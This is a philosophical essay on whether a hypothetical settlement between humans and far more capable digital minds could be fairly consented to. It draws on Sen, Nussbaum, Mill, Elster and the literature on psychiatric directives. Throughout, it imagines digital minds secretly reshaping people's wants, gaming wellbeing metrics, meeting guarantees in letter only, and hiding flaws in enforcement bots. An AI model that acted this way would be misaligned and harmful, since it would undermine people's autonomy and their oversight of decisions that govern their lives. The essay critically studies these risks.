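Even if digital minds may not overrule people, respecting people's wishes takes more than asking what they want and acting on the answer. According to the forum post *Consent across power differentials*, this is because a stronger party can manipulate, even by accident, any sign it uses to check whether it is respecting someone's wishes. The post's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. She wants to do what the child prefers, but she affects those preferences whenever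 she chooses what to put in front of him.

Much thinking about consent aims to protect people from selfish or malicious parties. According to the post, the problem remains when the stronger party acts out of love, because its power comes from intelligence, speed and knowledge as well as force. One possible solution is to reduce the inequality and make decisions jointly, but the post leaves open what form joint decisions should take and how two unequal parties could work that out. Equality may not be possible between humans and far more capable minds. The post more modestly suggests giving the weaker party room to change its mind and to notice things it could not have anticipated, instead of relying on one round of questions.

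If the child refuses what the babysitter hoped he would accept, she probably did not steer him into refusing. If he agrees, she cannot be as sure that she did not steer him. Similarly, a refusal of the settlement would be better evidence of what people want than an acceptance, because the digital minds would have had a motive to produce the acceptance. Their four-step argument wrongly discounts the refusal, which is the answer they influenced least.

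### AI designed to help people flourish

Some AI researchers now want systems to do more than carry out instructions and avoid harm. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, propose building AI that actively supports human flourishing. They argue that satisfying preferences is too narrow an aim, since people may prefer flattery to truth or quick answers to understanding. They compare a good AI system to a doctor or lawyer, who offers better judgment but leaves the final choice to the patient or client.

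To avoid paternalism, they distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorizes a system to help her act in line with her own deeper goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets or enforces the goals. An AI trainer may therefore nudge Diana off her phone if she asked it to do that. Forcing the settlement on people who had refused it would be technocratic imposition, even if it made them flourish.

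The distinction gives less guidance when the system can influence the authorization. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest measuring success partly by whether users feel more autonomous and competent, and whether they move from impulsive to reflective desires. These are better measures than clicks, but a far more capable mind could raise these scores by changing how people see themselves. For example, Ana, whose wants a digital mind secretly changed, might report feeling more in charge of her life than ever.

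Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled when a system may resist what a user says she wants, or what it should do if its view of her long-term good sharply contradicts hers. They also leave open who has the standing to define flourishing, whether individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination, and by what procedure. They prefer to spread the decision across many communities, each of which could adapt AI systems to its own values, so that no single company or government sets the standard for everyone. This could protect people from one developer's mistaken idea of the good life, but much less so if every community relied on the same digital minds to help work out its values.

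## Could guaranteed capabilities protect people when their choices cannot?

If people's choices are unreliable and nobody may overrule them, one remaining protection is to guarantee everyone certain opportunities, whatever they agree to. Sen called such opportunities capabilities and proposed looking at them instead of satisfaction. They might also help against a party that deliberately shapes what people want.

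### Fasting and starving

A capability is an opportunity, whereas a functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) illustrates the difference with Mahatma Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India. He was as undernourished as a famine victim, but he could have eaten and the victim could not.

A legal right is not enough to give someone a capability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), a woman has the right to vote and nobody would stop her, but the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no way of getting there. Resources are not enough either, since a bicycle gives mobility only to someone who can ride, in a place with usable roads and no custom that keeps her off them. So we cannot tell what people could do under the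 settlement from how rich it would make them.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, lists ten capabilities that a life worthy of human dignity requires. She argues that a society is not fully just, however rich it is, unless it brings every citizen up to a threshold level of all ten. The last column applies her list to the settlement.

| Capability | What people must be able to do | Could generous digital minds supply it? |
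|---|---|---|
| Life | Live a life of normal length | Yes, and a much longer one |
| Bodily health | Be healthy, well fed and housed | Yes |
| Bodily integrity | Move freely, be safe from violence, make their own sexual and reproductive choices | Yes, though perhaps not free movement beyond the human share |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Think, create and worship freely, with an adequate education | Yes, unless they use education to steer people |
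| Emotions | Love, grieve and feel justified anger without crippling fear | Yes |
| Practical reason | Form their own view of the good and reflect critically on their plans | Only if they leave people's judgment alone |
| Affiliation | Live with others, and have the social basis for self-respect as an equal | Friendship, yes; equal standing with digital minds, doubtful |
| Other species | Live in relation to animals and nature | Yes |
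| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy recreation | Yes |
| Control over one's environment | Take part effectively in political choices that govern their lives; hold property on equal terms | Property, largely; political control, only over human affairs |

Nussbaum wants governments to guarantee certain opportunities without making anyone use them. The Amish believe that taking part in politics is wrong, so compulsory voting would violate their beliefs, but they can still support everyone's right to vote. A woman who thinks women should live in seclusion can likewise support liberties for all women, even if she will hardly use them herself.

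The settlement conflicts most clearly with the last item on Nussbaum's list, which covers the political choices that govern a person's own life. The digital minds would decide whether to keep honouring the settlement, and that decision would govern every human life. A parliament for the human 0.01% would therefore not satisfy the item if it had no control over that decision, even though Nussbaum's wording does not obviously entitle anyone to a vote on a distant galaxy. Without some control, people would have the other nine capabilities only at the digital minds' discretion, as Oshana's contented serfs had their comforts only at their lord's.

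Mill saw a problem in proposals that the rich should look after the poor. *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism* (Pérez Salazar, 2021) quotes an 1845 review in which Mill argued that a duty to support people had never existed without near-absolute power over them. His examples were Russian serfdom and West Indian slavery.

In Nussbaum's theory, a society cannot make up for neglecting one capability by promoting the others. The digital minds therefore could not make up for people's lack of a say by giving them extra centuries of good health. But the theory does not specify what justice requires once everyone has reached the thresholds, so anyone who thinks that a 0.01% share of resources is too small in itself needs a different argument.

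### What a list adds when wants can change

An inspector could check much of the list without asking people whether they were content. She could look up how long they live and see whether the school timetable leaves out political history. Political control is harder to check. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is almost always easier to observe what people do than what they could do. If nobody attends a public meeting, the door may be locked or people may not be interested. The inspector would have to send volunteers to stand for office, request documents or propose ending the settlement, and see what happened to them.

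A guarantee of this type also holds when people stop wanting it. Nussbaum compares the right to vote with the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. Some motorcyclists would pay a lot for their freedom, while many citizens would pay little for the vote, and some would want to be paid to use it. She still considers the vote a basic entitlement and the freedom to ride without a helmet trivial, because what people would pay for a freedom does not settle whether justice requires it. Similarly, the great-grandchildren's willingness to sell their political rights for a concert ticket would not make the trade fair.

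### Rights that nobody can sell

A guarantee that people cannot give up, even by consenting, is an inalienable right. The best-known example is the right not to be a slave. Roman law let free people sell themselves into slavery until the emperor Diocletian forbade it. Robert Nozick thought that a free system would allow such sales, but John Stuart Mill thought the law was right to treat them as void.

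Mill argued that society should leave voluntary choices alone partly because what someone chooses is probably good for her, or at least bearable. A woman who sells herself into slavery gives up her freedom in a single act. If she is still enslaved ten years later, that is no evidence that slavery suits her, because she cannot leave. By the same reasoning, if people could not withdraw from the settlement, the digital minds could not cite centuries of calm as evidence that people approved of it.

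Ten (1980) finds Mill's argument unclear, since people give up some freedom whenever they sign a contract, often in return for money or comfort. For Ten, slavery differs because the slave gives up all freedom permanently. He suggests a better reason for refusing to enforce a slavery contract. If the slave comes to hate his condition and refuses to work, a court that enforced the contract would be helping the master harm someone who now objects. Refusing to enforce it therefore prevents harm to another person and is not paternalism. Ten would let courts enforce a limited form of servitude that the servant could end at frequent intervals.

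This argument works only if the slave objects, since a master who could make his slave love him would never have to go to court. Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, proposes that Mill should have allowed intervention only to prevent harm without consent, but a slave who had learned to consent would seem to fall outside that protection too. Gerald Dworkin avoids the problem by reading Mill as protecting a person's ability to make future choices, which a slave loses whether or not she minds. Pérez Salazar reports that Dworkin saw this could justify more paternalism than one might suspect. For example, a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet also risks losing the ability to make future choices.

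Ellerman (2024) holds that an institution that in effect treats a person as a non-person is illegitimate "even with consent". One of his examples is coverture, the old form of marriage in which a wife's legal identity merged into her husband's. She could be rich, healthy and happy and still have no legal standing of her own. Coverture is a weak comparison for the settlement's treatment of people's own affairs, in which they would keep their standing, but a stronger one for all other decisions, in which humans would have none.

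Feinberg's opposition to hard paternalism need not rule out such rights. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, his opposition concerns criminal bans, and a court that refuses to enforce a contract punishes nobody. Society could let people live under the settlement all their lives but refuse to enforce it against them. Nussbaum similarly thinks others should respect people's preference to live under a religious authority, as long as those people can leave.

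Mill also doubted that any agreement should be wholly irrevocable, except perhaps one about money or things worth money. The settlement includes both kinds of agreement. On his view, people might be able to permanently sell their claim to most of the universe's resources, but they should be able to take back their say over how others govern them.

### Opportunities that nobody comes to want

Suppose the digital minds accept all this. They give humans seats in the assembly that decides what happens to the other 99.99%, publish its business in plain language and teach every child how it works. They also arrange childhood so that nobody grows up wanting to attend, and the seats stay empty for a thousand years. Do people still have the capability to take part?

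On the usual definition, people do have the capability to attend, because a capability is something they can achieve if they choose, and anyone who chose to attend could do so. Similarly, a man who finds chess boring still has the capability to play it. But the digital minds have made sure that nobody will choose to attend, so the opportunity is real only in a situation those minds have ruled out.

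Nussbaum's definition is more demanding. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes a capability as a combination of internal formation and external possibility. The open door provides the external possibility. If internal formation means only skills, people have that too, since they all learned at school how the assembly works. But if it includes being able to appreciate reasons for attending, people who could not come to want to attend lack the capability, just as they would if the door were locked.

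The wider reading seems better because it distinguishes these people from the Amish. An Amish woman who does not vote can understand why others do, argue with them and perhaps change her mind. Someone whom digital minds have made immune to every reason for attending has lost these abilities, and with them part of her practical reason, the sixth capability on the list, even though the tenth looks intact.

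One could object that everyone is immune to some reasons. Many people could never come to want a life of silent prayer, yet we do not usually say that they lack the capability for it. The natural reply is that nobody made them that way on purpose. That distinction is fair, but it concerns how people came to have their wants, not what they can do.

Sen argues that capabilities cannot deal adequately with complaints about process. He imagines Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities order her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but they have still violated her freedom. Nobody gives orders in the assembly, but the process that emptied the seats may also be unfair. If it is, people would need a right against some forms of influence as well as a list of capabilities.

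When he discussed gambling houses, Mill saw considerable force in the argument that society may shield people from persuaders who stir up their inclinations for profit, but he would not say whether it justified punishing the owners. Digital minds that got 99.99% of all resources from people's indifference would have more to gain from such persuasion than any casino.

Nussbaum (2014) thinks that having capabilities available in a society motivates people and prevents pessimistic adaptive preferences, perhaps partly because people see others using them. If nobody among billions ever used an easy and seemingly important opportunity, such as taking part in politics, that would be a warning sign that something was probably blocking this effect. But the opportunity might also just be worthless, and digital minds that knew about the warning sign could avoid it by leaving a few people with a taste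 for politics.

Protecting the conditions in which people form their wants might be more effective. Mill thought the state should require every child to have an education but should not run most of the schools. He called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". Schools run by one group of digital minds would deserve the same suspicion. If many independent groups ran schools, some pupils might still grow up bored by the assembly, but no single group could ensure that all of them did.

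### Who writes the list, and who may change it?

A list of guaranteed capabilities also overrides preferences, since people who wanted to give up their say for good could not do so. This is a smaller intrusion than imposing the settlement, because nobody has to use the capabilities. But if the digital minds would only make a deal with people who gave up their say for good, those who didn't care about having one would miss out on a very good life to keep a right they never meant to use. A defender of the list could reply that these people's descendants might want a say. That reply is weaker if the people missing out are poor or ill.

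Another worry is that the list is parochial. Nussbaum keeps its items general so that each country can specify them differently. She also asks people to accept it only for political purposes, so a Roman Catholic can accept it without giving up her belief in the Church's authority. Sen denies that such freedoms are distinctively Western. He points out that Nelson Mandela learned about democracy as a boy from local meetings at the regent's house in Mqhekezweni, where everyone who wanted to speak could.

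But Nussbaum's list may be limited by its time, since she wrote it for a world in which only humans held political power. It does not include the ability to detect subtle influence or to understand the decisions of far more capable minds.

Sen refuses to fix a list partly for this reason. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on basic health and elementary education, but the internet later made access to the web an important capability. Discussion can also reveal freedoms that earlier lists missed. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles. People also need different lists for different purposes, such as measuring poverty or defining human rights. Sen accepts such lists but opposes a final one that theorists write without public discussion.

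Nussbaum also treats her list as open to revision, so she and Sen disagree less than it may seem. But she insists that some entitlements must be guaranteed whether or not people agree on them, so a country that sees no need to educate girls is wrong even if its citizens have debated the matter. She adds that Sen cannot simply favour freedom in general, since some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate, are unjust in themselves.

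Preference shaping makes it risky either to fix the list of guaranteed capabilities or to leave it open. People could not correct mistakes in a fixed list, but contented later generations might remove political control from an open one. Sen's account of public reasoning offers some protection. He thinks a claim to a right must be able to survive open and informed scrutiny, and that it does not count against a right if people neglect it under a regime that suppresses discussion. He also wants scrutiny to include outsiders, who can see a society's customs from a distance. On this view, a vote to remove an item would carry little weight if digital minds had steered the debate, and people would need critics whom those minds had not influenced.

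Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, objects that this procedure is not neutral, because it assumes that deliberation is valuable. That seems correct, but unless the list protects people's ability to deliberate, their revisions to it will not be their own.

Someone must also interpret the list, a task Nussbaum leaves to each society's citizens, legislatures and courts. "Effective" participation could mean a binding vote or a suggestion box. If digital minds made that choice, they could pick the suggestion box and satisfy the wording of the guarantee while giving people almost no influence. A human court would have less reason to do so, but it might not be able to tell whether the votes it ordered made any difference.

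## Can people bind themselves against their own future preferences?

A woman who values her say over the future may suspect that she will not always value it. If digital minds come to supply her entertainment, her children's schooling and half her conversation, in twenty years she might gladly sign a settlement that gives it up. She could try to prevent this now by making it impossible for her to sign, or by asking someone to ignore her signature. Philosophers call this precommitment, and such an arrangement a Ulysses contract.

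### Ulysses and the Sirens

In the *Odyssey*, the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and live, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. Elster made this the standard model of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens*. *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of his *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), explains that people bind themselves against passion, changes in their preferences, and their tendency to abandon plans as time passes. They do so by removing an option, making it more expensive, delaying it, or keeping themselves from learning that it exists.

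Pettigrew (2021) gives a more everyday example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. Before logging on to social media, a man most wants to spend five minutes there, but he would rather spend none than thirty. He knows that once he logs on he will want thirty, and that afterwards he will wish he had stopped at five. If he does nothing to limit himself, he will therefore stay off altogether, which is his second choice. If he installs an app that logs him off after five minutes, he gets his first choice, apart from the trouble of installing it.

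Foresight alone would let the woman protect her say by avoiding digital minds, but she would lose their medicine, teaching and company. Binding would let her have these and keep her say, if it reliably stopped her from signing the settlement.

János Kis's *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009) explains why Ulysses keeps his autonomy even though his crew tie him up. Ulysses is lucid when he gives the order and expects to be out of his mind later. He identifies with the earlier decision and disowns the later one. His instructions are also so precise that the crew have nothing to decide. This kind of binding works if the person foresees the change, has an enforcer they can trust, and has a reason to favour their earlier self over their later one.

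Lack of foresight is already a problem under the settlement. Circe had warned Ulysses exactly where the danger lay, but Ana would have had to guard against something she could not see, because a digital mind secretly changed her wants over several years. Clara grew up indifferent to governing, so there was never a time when she wanted a say and could have acted to protect it.

### Which self should win?

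The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. One answer is that Ulysses holds the same view before and after the song, and disagrees only while enchanted. Spinoza, whom Elster quotes, noted that Ulysses thanked his comrades afterwards. The man with the app would also be grateful by half past one. But if a change is permanent, no later self returns to the old view, so the earlier and later selves disagree.

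Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that request and help her order fast food. If she is just hungry, she resembles Ulysses asking to be untied from the mast. If she has thought for a year and decided she would rather eat what she likes than live a little longer, an assistant that refuses her is overruling a competent adult. The assistant receives the same request in both cases. Always enforcing her earlier request would also produce the lock-in that Carroll's formal model predicts.

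*Persons and Promises* (Futility Closet, 2016) quotes a case by Derek Parfit in which a young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, and asks her to regard any husband who wants to revoke it as a corrupted later self. Years later, after his ideals have faded, he asks her to release him and she refuses. Parfit thinks she is right, because she made the promise to the young man and the older one cannot release her from it.

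But if the older man is someone else, the young man gave away land that another person was going to inherit. If he is the same person, he should be able to release his wife from a promise she made to him. Parfit thinks the connection between earlier and later selves comes in degrees, which makes this dilemma less severe but does not remove it.

Readers may also side with the wife because they like what the young man wanted. Suppose instead that a young landowner despises the peasants and fears that age will make him soft. He signs a document that keeps the land from them and extracts the same promise from his wife. At forty he is ashamed and asks her to release him. Her refusal would be much harder to admire, although the two cases have the same structure. So an earlier self does not have authority over a later one just because it came first.

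Real patients face this problem when they leave instructions in case they develop dementia. *Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) discusses the case of Margo, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) introduced in 1993. Margo has advanced dementia. She spends hours gazing at the same magazines, eats heartily and is by all accounts happy. Years earlier she made clear that she did not want anyone to prolong her life in this condition. If she catches pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure, should doctors give them to her?

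Dworkin thought doctors should respect Margo's earlier decision. He argued that people care about the shape of their lives as well as about enjoying each day, and that only the earlier Margo could judge her life as a whole. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, he rejects the view that severe dementia ends one person and begins another. His position depends on this, because otherwise the earlier Margo would be deciding that doctors should let a different woman die.

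In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the law professor Rebecca Dresser replied that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten death. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, she has also pointed out that people who write directives may not imagine what life with dementia would be like for them. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that society has a duty to protect the interests of people with disabilities.

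The evidence on illness supports her doubts about foresight, since healthy people expected dialysis patients to feel much worse than the patients did. But Margo could have foreseen that she would be cheerful and still not have wanted her life to end that way. Similarly, a woman who binds herself against the settlement may know that she would be happy under it. Her case for binding is weaker than Margo's in one respect, because if she comes to like the settlement she can still understand her former reasons and reject them, which Margo can no longer do.

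### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes core parts of who someone is, including some of their central values. In Pettigrew's example, a man sees his close friends often and helps to run an evening club for disabled adults. He prefers this life to being a parent, but he knows he would come to prefer parenthood if he adopted a child. He has no reason to regard either preference as a mistake. Asking which preferences he would prefer to have may not help, because he would probably answer differently after adopting.

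We could let the later self decide by asking whether he is glad. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use a similar test for nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice. A nudge is acceptable, roughly, if the person is happy with it after learning how it worked. Pettigrew, drawing on work by Paul and Sunstein, imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make the man adopt. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad it did. The government passes the test but seems to have violated his autonomy.

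Pettigrew favours treating a person's successive selves as a group. When one of them has to decide, it should use a weighted average of how much each self values each outcome, including the future selves the choice would bring about. The invented scores below, from 0 to 10, show how this works for a woman considering the settlement.

| | Life under the settlement | Life with a say |
|---|---|---|
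| Past self | 2 | 8 |
| Present self | 2 | 7 |
| Future self that the choice would produce | 10 | 6 |
| Average, equal weights | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Average, 60% on the future self and 20% on each of the others | 6.8 | 6.6 |

With equal weights she should refuse, but with more weight on the future she should sign. Pettigrew leaves open how to set the weights, and whether past selves should count at all. A digital mind could affect the result by deciding how contented the future self will be. If that self scored the settlement at 7 instead of 10, the settlement would get only 5.0 in the last row. The past self's scores are the only ones the digital mind can no longer change, provided someone reliable recorded them. That is a reason to count them, though Pettigrew warns elsewhere against giving "the dead hand of the past" too much influence.

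### What psychiatric patients want and what helps them

Some people with severe mental illness write self-binding directives, instructing doctors to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse at the time. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that these directives, unlike ordinary psychiatric ones, cannot be revoked by the patient in the circumstances they were written for.

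Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 932 who reported a diagnosis, 719 (77%) liked the idea of a plan that would hold even if they disagreed with it while ill. The researchers analysed the reasons given by 565 respondents. Of these, 463 supported such a plan, and 411 of those supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. Many knew this from experience, since 62% of the 565 had been in hospital for their mental health.

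Of the 65 who gave reasons for rejecting the idea, 26 said their thinking when ill was still valid. One enjoyed being manic and got a lot done. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Others worried that a plan would go out of date, and four feared undue influence from relatives, clinicians or others. Support among patients in general may be lower than the survey found, because only about 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed it and the question opened with the statement that some people think such plans are a good idea.

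Like Ulysses, most of these patients return to their earlier view. Their illness comes in episodes, so they have done this repeatedly and can say which self they trust. Someone who came to like the settlement would probably not return to their earlier view, and so could never confirm that the binding had been right.

Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compared the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom and found that only Dutch law explicitly provides for self-binding directives. An independent doctor must confirm that the patient is competent to write one. The directive must state when treatment should start, what it should be, how long it may last and when it must stop. But legal authorization can take more than four weeks, which is a long time in a crisis. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), who interviewed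 21 people with experience of Dutch directives, report that very few patients have completed one. Patients who had done so valued being able to get treatment before they became dangerous.

Randomized trials have tested weaker documents, which record a patient's wishes without binding anyone. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 394 people in France who had been compulsorily admitted in the previous year. Half received a directive form and an offer of help from a peer worker, a person who has had mental health problems and is trained to support patients. Over the next year, 27.0% of this group were compulsorily admitted, compared with 39.9% of the others. A meta-analysis of five earlier trials had found a 25% reduction in compulsory admissions.

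The share admitted for any reason was similar in the two groups, 35.7% and 39.9%, so the help seems to have made admissions less coercive rather than much less common. Only 29 people in the first group used a directive during a crisis, so some of the benefit may have come from talking to the peer worker. The trial is good evidence that planning ahead can reduce coercion, but it did not test whether overriding a patient's refusal helps.

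### Constitutions and enforcers

Societies also try to restrict their own future choices. Spinoza compared Ulysses to a king who instructs his judges to ignore any unlawful order he might give. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster suggested that modern democracies do something similar when they hold elections at fixed intervals or make the central bank independent.

In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster admits that he took the idea of political self-binding more seriously than it deserved. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster considers this an exaggeration but closer to the truth than his earlier view. For example, the French constitution of 1791 forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature, but the king had no part in making that rule. A majority of 51% that expects to lose support can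 also write its policy into a constitution that only two-thirds can amend. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (2006), Elster adds that constitutions bind much less tightly than a savings scheme that lets nobody withdraw money before Christmas.

Elster also points out that a person can bind themselves by handing money to a bank, but a society usually has nothing outside it, apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, that can stop it from changing its mind. Digital minds could fill this role for humanity, since they would be outside human society and powerful enough to hold it to its decisions. But they would also be the ones to benefit if humanity abandoned those decisions.

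Kis sets out objections by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues that a later majority may disagree with an earlier one in good faith, without being irrational. Waldron adds that judges have to interpret abstract principles, whereas Ulysses's crew only had to follow an exact order. Kis replies that binding can be justified even if everyone stays rational, as long as one way of deciding is more likely than another to produce correct decisions. People could then control the enforcer by some means other than exact orders. This reply suits the settlement better than the story of Ulysses does, because someone who came to want the settlement might be sane, and a rule against giving up power permanently in a single vote could still lead to better decisions.

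Bostrom and Shulman discuss treaty bots, AI systems that enforce agreements. Two parties that distrust each other could build one together so that both understand it, but this fails if one side cannot detect flaws that the other has hidden. Or the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side inspect it, but this fails if the less capable side cannot design a good enough one. The first method would probably fail between humans and digital minds because humans would miss hidden flaws. The second looks more promising for a simple task such as rejecting signatures before a certain date, though a bot built by humans might be unable to enforce even that against far more capable minds.

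### Saved selves and human substitutes

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a safeguard that only digital minds could use directly. Before a digital mind changes its motives, someone could save a copy of its current state. After the change, the saved copy could observe the results and approve or veto them.

This would answer Dresser's worry about foresight, because the earlier self would judge the new life after seeing it. But the copy would still judge by its old values, and might reject changes it would have welcomed after living through them. Someone must also decide what to show it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would let attackers experiment to find a mind's psychological weaknesses. An attacker could test presentations on spare copies until it found one that would win the saved copy's approval.

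They also advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially changes that could remove the will to reverse them. They worry that new motives can persist because a person who has them does not want to lose them. Humans cannot save copies of themselves, but they could use some substitutes.

| Device | How it could apply to the settlement | What it protects against | Main weakness |
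|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | A signature counts only if the person confirms it five years later | Passing moods and well-timed offers | Does little against slow or lasting changes |
| Recorded wishes | Before signing, people hear what they said about it ten years earlier | Changes they had not noticed | They can disown the record, which cannot reply |
| Veto by unexposed people | People who have lived apart from digital minds must agree | Influence that reaches everyone else | They may know little of what they are vetoing |
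| Expiry date | The settlement ends after twenty years unless people renew it | Losing everything through one decision | Contented people will renew it |

Some constitutions already use waiting periods. In Norway, one parliament must propose an amendment and a later one adopt it, and in Sweden two successive parliaments must pass it. One route in Bulgaria requires three votes on three different days. These delays can outlast a panic, but they would not stop a digital mind willing to spend thirty years shaping what people want through schools and entertainment.

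The veto is most like a saved copy and the Russian's wife. It also resembles the wax that kept Ulysses's crew, who enforced his plan, from hearing the song. But the people with the veto, unlike a saved copy, would not be the person whose choice they blocked. Their veto would be part of that person's own plan if that person had chosen them, but ordinary paternalism if a government had appointed them. They would also have to be truly isolated, which would be hard to guarantee for decades against minds that wanted to reach them.

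With an expiry date, nobody has to decide whether the earlier or the later self is right, because control returns to humans unless they give it away again. But an expiry date protects people only if the digital minds would hand back control, and the waiting period and the veto depend on their cooperation too.

### Binding the wrong self

Ulysses gave his orders before his wants had changed, but someone whose wants have already changed can use the same kind of advance instruction to entrench the change. Digital minds might invite Ana, who is now content, to tell them to ignore her if her political ambition ever returns. The Dutch safeguards would not help her, because an independent doctor would find her competent. To be safe, people would have to bind themselves before the shaping began, and they may not be able to tell when it began.

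The enforcer may also be what changes the person's preferences. In another version of Alice's story, developers have trained her assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health instead of holding her to her original request. She ends up content with her unhealthy habits and has no complaint, even though the contract has failed. An enforcer that does not talk to the person, like the app that logs the man off, is safer because it has fewer ways to change a person's mind, but it also cannot recognize a good reason for an exception.

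Even a faithful enforcer can prevent people from becoming better. Pettigrew objects to resolute choice, the theory that people should make the plan they now like best and follow it exactly. Under this theory, someone who adopted a plan for their whole life could never rationally form new preferences and act on them. Holt, who came to love a child after years of not wanting one, could have signed a contract at twenty that made parenthood impossible. Pettigrew notes that many theorists think removing someone's options reduces their autonomy. If each successive self has its own autonomy, binding takes some away from the later self, even if the person's life as a whole is more self-directed.

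People could reduce this drawback by binding themselves to a procedure for changing their minds instead of to a particular answer. The woman who values her say could ask a friend to reject her signature until she had spent six months away from digital minds and talked with people who had refused the settlement. A sincere change of heart could survive this process, but so could one that a digital mind had designed to last. A ten-year wait would catch more of the designed changes, but it would also delay her longer if her change of heart were sincere.

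## Can a digital mind rely on what people would have agreed to?

Waiting periods and renewal votes protect people only if someone asks for their consent. A digital mind that could predict their answer might think it unnecessary to ask. Doctors normally need consent to give a blood transfusion, but if an unconscious patient will die without one, they give it anyway. The natural explanation is that she would have agreed had she been awake. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent.

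Digital minds could argue for the settlement in the same way. If they had modelled everyone well enough to know that most people would accept it after thinking about it for a month, they might impose it at once to save them that time.

### A contract that nobody made

Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He was criticizing a theory of justice that relied on an imaginary agreement. In one of his examples, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, and argues that the other would have agreed to this rule before the game. Dworkin thinks this is only a way of claiming that the rule is fair, so the argument fails if the other player can show that it is unfair.

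In his second example, the owner of a painting doesn't know its value on Monday and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have accepted that price on Monday. Many people today might give up their say over the future for little because they have little idea what it could be worth. Even if digital minds predicted this correctly, they would not be entitled to hold people to those terms once people had learned more.

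Dworkin makes an exception for an unconscious patient who would have agreed to a transfusion at the time it was given. The patient loses nothing by not being consulted. It is hard to extend this exception to eight billion people who are conscious and can be consulted.

Enoch discusses another objection, that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification even in the patient's case. She would have agreed to the transfusion because she wants to live and cares about particular people and projects. Those reasons seem enough to justify it, and her hypothetical consent seems only to follow from them. Similarly, if people would accept the settlement because it offers long and healthy lives, digital minds might as well cite that benefit directly.

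Enoch replies that the patient could have had many reasons for agreeing, such as a fear of death, obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctors may treat her whichever reason she would have had, then the fact that she would have agreed matters to them, not her particular reason. He compares this with explanations in science, where a biologist may need to know only that a substance dissolves in water, not which of several possible physical structures makes it soluble.

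He thinks this reply works for conditions such as "if she were awake" but may fail for "if she were rational". Asking what a rational person would accept is arguably already asking whether there are good reasons to accept it.

### When hypothetical consent counts

To find out when hypothetical consent matters, Enoch adds unconscious versions of his two patients who refuse blood, the Christian Scientist and the man terrified of needles.

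| Patient | Would they agree if awake? | What a transfusion would go against | Enoch's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, no objection to transfusions | Yes | Nothing | Permissible, perhaps required |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | No | A fear he does not identify with | Permissible, perhaps required |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | No | A deep commitment | Still troubling; he is unsure whether it is permissible |
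| Conscious, afraid of needles | He refuses | His decision | Troubling; unsure |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | She refuses | Her decision and a deep commitment | More troubling than the case above; unsure |

The second and third patients would both refuse if they were awake, so predicting their answers cannot explain the difference between them. Asking what they would choose if they were rational doesn't help, because we can suppose that both would then accept the blood. Their later reactions don't settle it either. The Christian Scientist might be happy to have survived and the anxious man horrified, but the difference between them would remain. Enoch thinks it would be much worse to hide the transfusion from her than from him.

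He explains the difference by non-alienation, as he does with the conscious patients. Hypothetical consent can serve that value. Doctors can show some respect for an unconscious woman's commitments by treating her as she would have wanted, provided that the answer she would have given reflects those commitments and not a passing fear.

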